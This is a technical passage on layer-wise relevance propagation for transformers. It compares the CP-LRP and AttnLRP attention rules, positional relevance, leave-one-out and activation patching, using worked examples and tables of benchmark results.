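None of the benchmarks described so far scores maps against both keys, but one that does could be built from existing parts. In the DiFull grids of Rao and colleagues, a photograph can show the class in question without being connected to that class's score, which makes it an input like $x_3$. Adding tetrominoes with correlated backgrounds to the connected cells would supply inputs like $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a disconnected cell of plain noise would supply one like $x_4$.

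## Relevance rules for transformers and their check by intervention

Most of the benchmarks with known answers used networks that add up weighted inputs and pass the sums through ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another, and the older propagation rules fail at those multiplications. Researchers mostly check the newer rules by intervention, which means removing or replacing something and measuring how much the output changes.

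### Attention and layer normalization

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention step, learned weights turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The output for token $j$ is a weighted average of the values, where the weights depend on how well the query of token $j$ matches each key:

$$Z_{ji} = \frac{Q_j \cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{Z_{ji'}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i.$$

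Here $d$ is the length of the query vectors, and the middle step is a softmax. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε for stability:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \varepsilon}}.$$

The gradient × input scores sum to the rate at which the output grows when all inputs grow in proportion. In a ReLU network without biases, the output grows in the same proportion, so the scores sum to the output. For a product of two inputs, raising both by 1% raises the product by about 2%, so the scores sum to twice the output. Attention contains such products because the weights and the values both depend on the tokens. In normalization, raising every entry by 1% also raises the standard deviation by 1%, so the output hardly changes and the scores sum to almost zero.

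Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out both effects. For normalization they prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{var}(x)}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 1/100,000 of the total relevance remains. Individual scores can still be large, but they nearly cancel out. For attention, the mismatch depends on the covariance between the tokens' vectors and the tokens' match with the query. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the network calculates the match from those same vectors.

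### Two rules for attention

CP-LRP, the method that Ali and colleagues propose, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer with weights $A_{ji}$, and the z-rule applies. For entry $p$ of each value vector,

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{O_{jp}} R_{O_{jp}}.$$

Normalization becomes a subtraction of the mean followed by a fixed rescaling, which cancels out:

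$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{x_j - \mathrm{mean}(x)} R(y_j).$$

The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of activations in the mean. Blocking the gradient at the attention weights and the standard deviation, then computing gradient × input, gives the same scores. Ali and colleagues report that the method beat existing ones on most of their tasks, which covered film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules.

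AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also passes relevance to the queries and keys. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its formulas. Leaving aside the stabilizers, the first step gives half the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights:

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}} R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}} R_{O_{jp}}.$$

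The second step approximates the softmax by a linear function near the current input:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\left(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\right).$$

The last step splits the relevance of each match $Z_{ji}$ equally between the query and the key, then divides each half among the entries of that query or key in proportion to their contribution to the match.

An example with two tokens shows the difference. Suppose a query of 1 from another sequence attends to tokens with keys 2.1 and 1 and values 4 and 0. The attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is about 3.

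| Part | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key of token 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Key of token 2 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Query | 0.83 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Total | 4.65 | 3 | 1.91 |

AttnLRP first assigns a relevance of 1.5 to the value of token 1 and 1.5 to its attention weight. The softmax rule turns the attention weight's 1.5 into $2.1 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.5) = 0.79$ for the first match and $1 \times (0 - 0.25 \times 1.5) = -0.38$ for the second. Half of each result goes to the corresponding key, and the other halves go to the query, where they add up to 0.21.

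If we remove token 1, all the attention goes to token 2 and the output falls from 3 to 0. If we remove token 2, the output rises to 4. The effects of the two tokens are therefore 3 and −1. CP-LRP matches the first effect exactly but misses the second, because token 2 matters only by drawing attention away from token 1. AttnLRP correctly gives token 2 a negative score, but both of its token scores are too small. CP-LRP also gives the query a score of zero, although changing the query from 1 to −1 would swap the attention weights and lower the output to 1.

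You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but here the softmax passes on only 0.41 of the 1.5 it receives. The rest stays in the constant term of the linear approximation.

Some published results for CP-LRP may also understate how well it performs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had no rule for the activation functions in the fully connected blocks between them. Comparisons that used this code partly measured the effect of the missing rule.

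### Relevance for token positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier rules gave this information no relevance of its own. Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the word's vector $E_i$. For these, the extension divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$ in proportion, entry by entry:

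$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i).$$

If the word contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1, the position gets a quarter of the relevance.

Many newer language models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The relevance of the rotation at position $i$ is then

$$R(\mathrm{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{Q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{K}_i),$$

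where the tildes mark the rotated vectors. This needs a method like AttnLRP underneath, since CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance to pass on. A token's final score adds the positive word relevance to the positive position relevance from every layer. Dropping the negative parts means that no token can appear to oppose the output, and the final scores need not sum to the output.

The extension improved on AttnLRP in most perturbation tests. For LLaMA 2 7B, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews, one measure rose from 0.779 to 0.796. For LLaMA 3 8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On image transformers of three sizes, masking the least relevant patches first did less damage with the extension than with AttnLRP. When Bakish and colleagues masked the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in three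 of six comparisons.

They also found that position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, and take this as evidence that position matters a great deal. With rotated queries and keys, however, position relevance averages the relevance of whole queries and keys, which also depend on the word. Moving a word while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed would test the role of position more directly.

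### Comparison with leave-one-out

You and colleagues compared both attention rules with leave-one-out, which removes one token and records the change in the output:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

For a linear model, the change in output from removing an input feature equals that feature's z-rule score. For a transformer, measuring this change takes one forward pass per token, while LRP scores all tokens in a single backward pass. The experiments used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB), and removed tokens by masking them in the attention step.

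In the table, the removal gap compares the model's output when the least relevant tokens are removed first with its output when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the value vectors.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
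| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP clearly agrees better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does on short sentences, but the two are nearly tied on long reviews. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement to its softmax rule. If all the attention scores are large but similar, the attention weights look uniform, and the local slope is a poor guide to what will happen when a token is removed. They tested this explanation by switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in subsets of layers. The largest gains came from the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST.

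This experiment doesn't isolate the softmax, because switching to CP-LRP also removes AttnLRP's rule of giving half of the relevance to the attention weights. The values then receive twice as much relevance, which changes the balance between the attention step and the skip connection around it. A third version could give the values half of the relevance and discard the rest. If it agreed with leave-one-out as well as CP-LRP does, the softmax rule would be the likely cause of the difference.

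The equal split also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. The scores are $(6, 6, 12)$ if a program first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$. Both programs compute the same function, and leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24 because setting any input to zero removes the whole output.

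They found the same effect in two small digit classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The classifiers had identical weights but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers correlated at 0.79 with each other and at about zero with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave both classifiers the same scores, but they correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method that is unaffected by the order of multiplication can still disagree with leave-one-out.

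Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its ranking had a removal gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. Long reviews often repeat a judgement in several words, so removing one of those words changes the model's output little, while removing all of them changes it a lot. A method can therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out and still find what the model used.

### A backward game on a vision transformer

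The sharpened αβ-rule from an earlier section comes from a framework in *Playing the Network Backward* that treats the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output and moves down the network one connection at a time. The turn passes to the other player only when a connection's weight is negative. Each path's value is the product of the absolute values of its weights. The gradient for an input is the total value of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total value of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

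In the small network from the first section, where the output is $h_1 - h_2$, one path to $x_1$ runs through $h_1$ and counts 1 for the first player. The other runs through $h_2$ and counts 2 for the opponent, so the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 1 − 2 = −1. Both paths to $x_2$ end on the first player's turn, because the one through $h_2$ crosses two negative weights. They count 1 and 0.5, so the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 1.5. A second game, in which the players choose connections according to the connections' contributions, reproduces the αβ-rule.

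At an attention step, the game keeps the attention weights fixed as computed in the forward pass and sends relevance only through the value vectors, as CP-LRP does. On ViT-B/16, using the ordinary gradient through the whole attention block instead lowered the share of relevance on the object from 71.1% to 62.4%.

AttnLRP did better on deletion, as the earlier comparison showed. Tuning the game's rule for that test brought its score only to 6.78, compared with 6.43 for AttnLRP (lower is better). Deletion is a more direct test of what the network uses than agreement with an object's outline, so this result is evidence for AttnLRP. It is weak evidence about the attention step in particular, because the two methods also use different rules in their linear layers.

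The researchers also used the framework to compare the paths before summing them into a map. When they randomized the network's layers from the top, the distribution of paths changed sharply at the first layer and then stayed about as different from the original as in a fully random network. Yet for the plain αβ-rule on ViT-B/16, the sizes of the map's values kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of any method tested. Much of the change in the backward calculation disappeared when the paths were summed at each pixel. Comparing the paths helps to locate this failure, but someone who sees only the map would still miss the change.

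Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, gave AttnLRP a more practical test. They studied models that answer questions about images or sounds and sometimes contradict them. These errors often occurred when the image or sound tokens had little relevance. At each generated word, the researchers adjusted the keys and values to raise that relevance while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals. On questions about whether an object was in a picture, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8% to 87.9%.

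This shows that AttnLRP scores can guide useful changes to a model, but not that they accurately explain the original answers, since other changes to the keys and values might also help. MemVR, a method that alters a model's hidden activations without using relevance, reached 86.9% on the same questions.

### Patching internal components

Attribution methods can also score the parts inside a language model. Here the standard intervention is activation patching, which runs the model on one input but replaces the activation of one component with its activation from another input. For a component $n$ and an output measure $L$, the effect is

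$$c(n) = L\big(x_{\text{original}} \text{ with } n \text{ set to } n(x_{\text{patch}})\big) - L(x_{\text{original}}),$$

averaged over many pairs of inputs. Every component needs its own run, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

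*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ. A component's relevance is its activation times ρ, by analogy with gradient × input. For normalization, RelP holds the standard deviation fixed, as in CP-LRP. It treats activation functions as multiplication by a fixed factor, and in models that multiply two branches together, it gives each branch half the relevance.

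A simplified normalization step shows why this can help. Suppose the step divides the vector $(3, 4)$ by its length of 5, and the output is the first entry, 0.6. Patching that entry from 3 to −3 leaves the length unchanged, so the output changes by −1.2. The gradient is 0.128 and predicts a change of −0.77. LRP holds the length fixed, which gives a coefficient of 0.2 and predicts the correct change of −1.2. But if patching raised the entry from 3 to 9, the output would rise by 0.31. The gradient would predict a rise of 0.77 and the LRP coefficient a rise of 1.2, so the LRP coefficient would be less accurate.

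The experiment used sentences such as "Then, Bob and Alice went to the shop. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". The patch version swaps the names. The two sentences differ only in the names, so their activations probably have similar lengths, which favours RelP. The table gives the correlation with true patching over 100 such pairs. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the MLP outputs come from the fully connected blocks.

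| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | MLP, gradient | MLP, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
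| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP improves strikingly on the gradient for MLP outputs, especially in GPT-2 large. It gains little for attention outputs, where the gradient already had a correlation of at least 0.88 in six of the eight models, and it does slightly worse than the gradient in GPT-2 small. The results for Qwen2-7B are the most worrying, because RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62 in the largest model tested, where a fast approximation would be most useful.

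RelP used no special rule for attention, and its coefficients inside an attention step are ordinary gradients. Its success therefore supports the rules for normalization and activation functions, but is not evidence on whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP treats attention better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that a more careful choice of attention rule might improve the weaker results.

### Different rules for different networks

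The best attention rule seems to vary from one network to another. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) studied models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Cell2Sentence gives a language model the names of the most active genes in order of activity, while scGPT combines each gene's name with its activity level. The study compared methods by a removal gap like the one in the leave-one-out study.

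| Method | Cell2Sentence on Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence on Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

LRP with fixed attention weights worked better on Gemma2, and AttnLRP worked better on the other two models. The task was the same for both Cell2Sentence models, so the difference comes from the networks. This difference is small compared with the gap between either version of LRP and gradient × input. The negative scores for gradient × input mean that removing its lowest-ranked genes did more damage than removing its highest-ranked ones.

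The researchers also explained a model that predicts how a cell responds to a change in one gene. Switching between the two attention rules in part of this model hardly changed the ranking of genes. There is good evidence that the model uses the input that identifies the altered gene. When the researchers removed this input, the correlation between predicted and real responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, and the size of the change in each output had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the input's relevance.

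Informational use was harder to establish. The data came from a simulation, so the researchers knew which genes regulated which. Relevance scores recovered the true targets about as well as the model's predictions did, but much less well than the differences between altered and unaltered cells in the data. When the researchers checked only the six genes that responded most strongly to each alteration, the scores matched the true network no better than they matched rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. The scores identified genes that respond strongly but did not show which of them the altered gene regulates directly.

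Choosing rules for each network also takes programming work. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, note that the standard software for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of every model it supports. They instead attach rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 networks. This makes the rules easier to apply to a new model, but the scores for $x_1 x_2 x_3$ still depend on which multiplication the program performs first.

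### Components that stand in for one another

Agreement with an intervention is the most direct evidence of functional use that these studies offer, but it can mislead when a network has a backup. Suppose a component $h$ has an activation of 1, a backup computes $\max(0, 0.9 - h)$, and the network outputs their sum. In the normal run the backup outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from $h$ and the z-rule gives $h$ a score of 1. If we set $h$ to zero, the backup outputs 0.9, so the network's output falls by only 0.1 and patching gives $h$ an effect of 0.1.

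Both numbers are correct. The z-rule describes where the output came from in this run, and patching describes what would happen without $h$. The patching result also depends on the size of the change. Lowering $h$ from 1 to 0.95, for example, leaves the backup inactive and lowers the output by the full 0.05. An attribution method that matched the effect of removing $h$ would give almost no credit to the component that produced the output. Such a method would be right for someone looking for parts to delete, but not for someone who wants to know how the model arrived at its answer.

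Removing components together can reveal backups. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper when they looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that match a verb to its subject. They used RelP to select a circuit, a small set of internal features, and measured how well the model did with only that circuit intact:

$$\frac{L(\text{circuit}) - L(\text{nothing})}{L(\text{whole model}) - L(\text{nothing})}.$$

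"Nothing" means that every component has its average activation. They then computed the same fraction for everything outside the circuit. If the circuit had missed a backup, the remaining parts could still do the task and this second fraction would stay high. Removing only a few of the selected features severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not fully replace them. When they built circuits from individual neurons instead, they had to remove hundreds to do similar damage.

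This test checks one group at a time, and it can't show which components in the group compensate for each other. Checking every pair among 1,000 components would take 499,500 patched runs for each pair of inputs, and checking larger groups would take far more.
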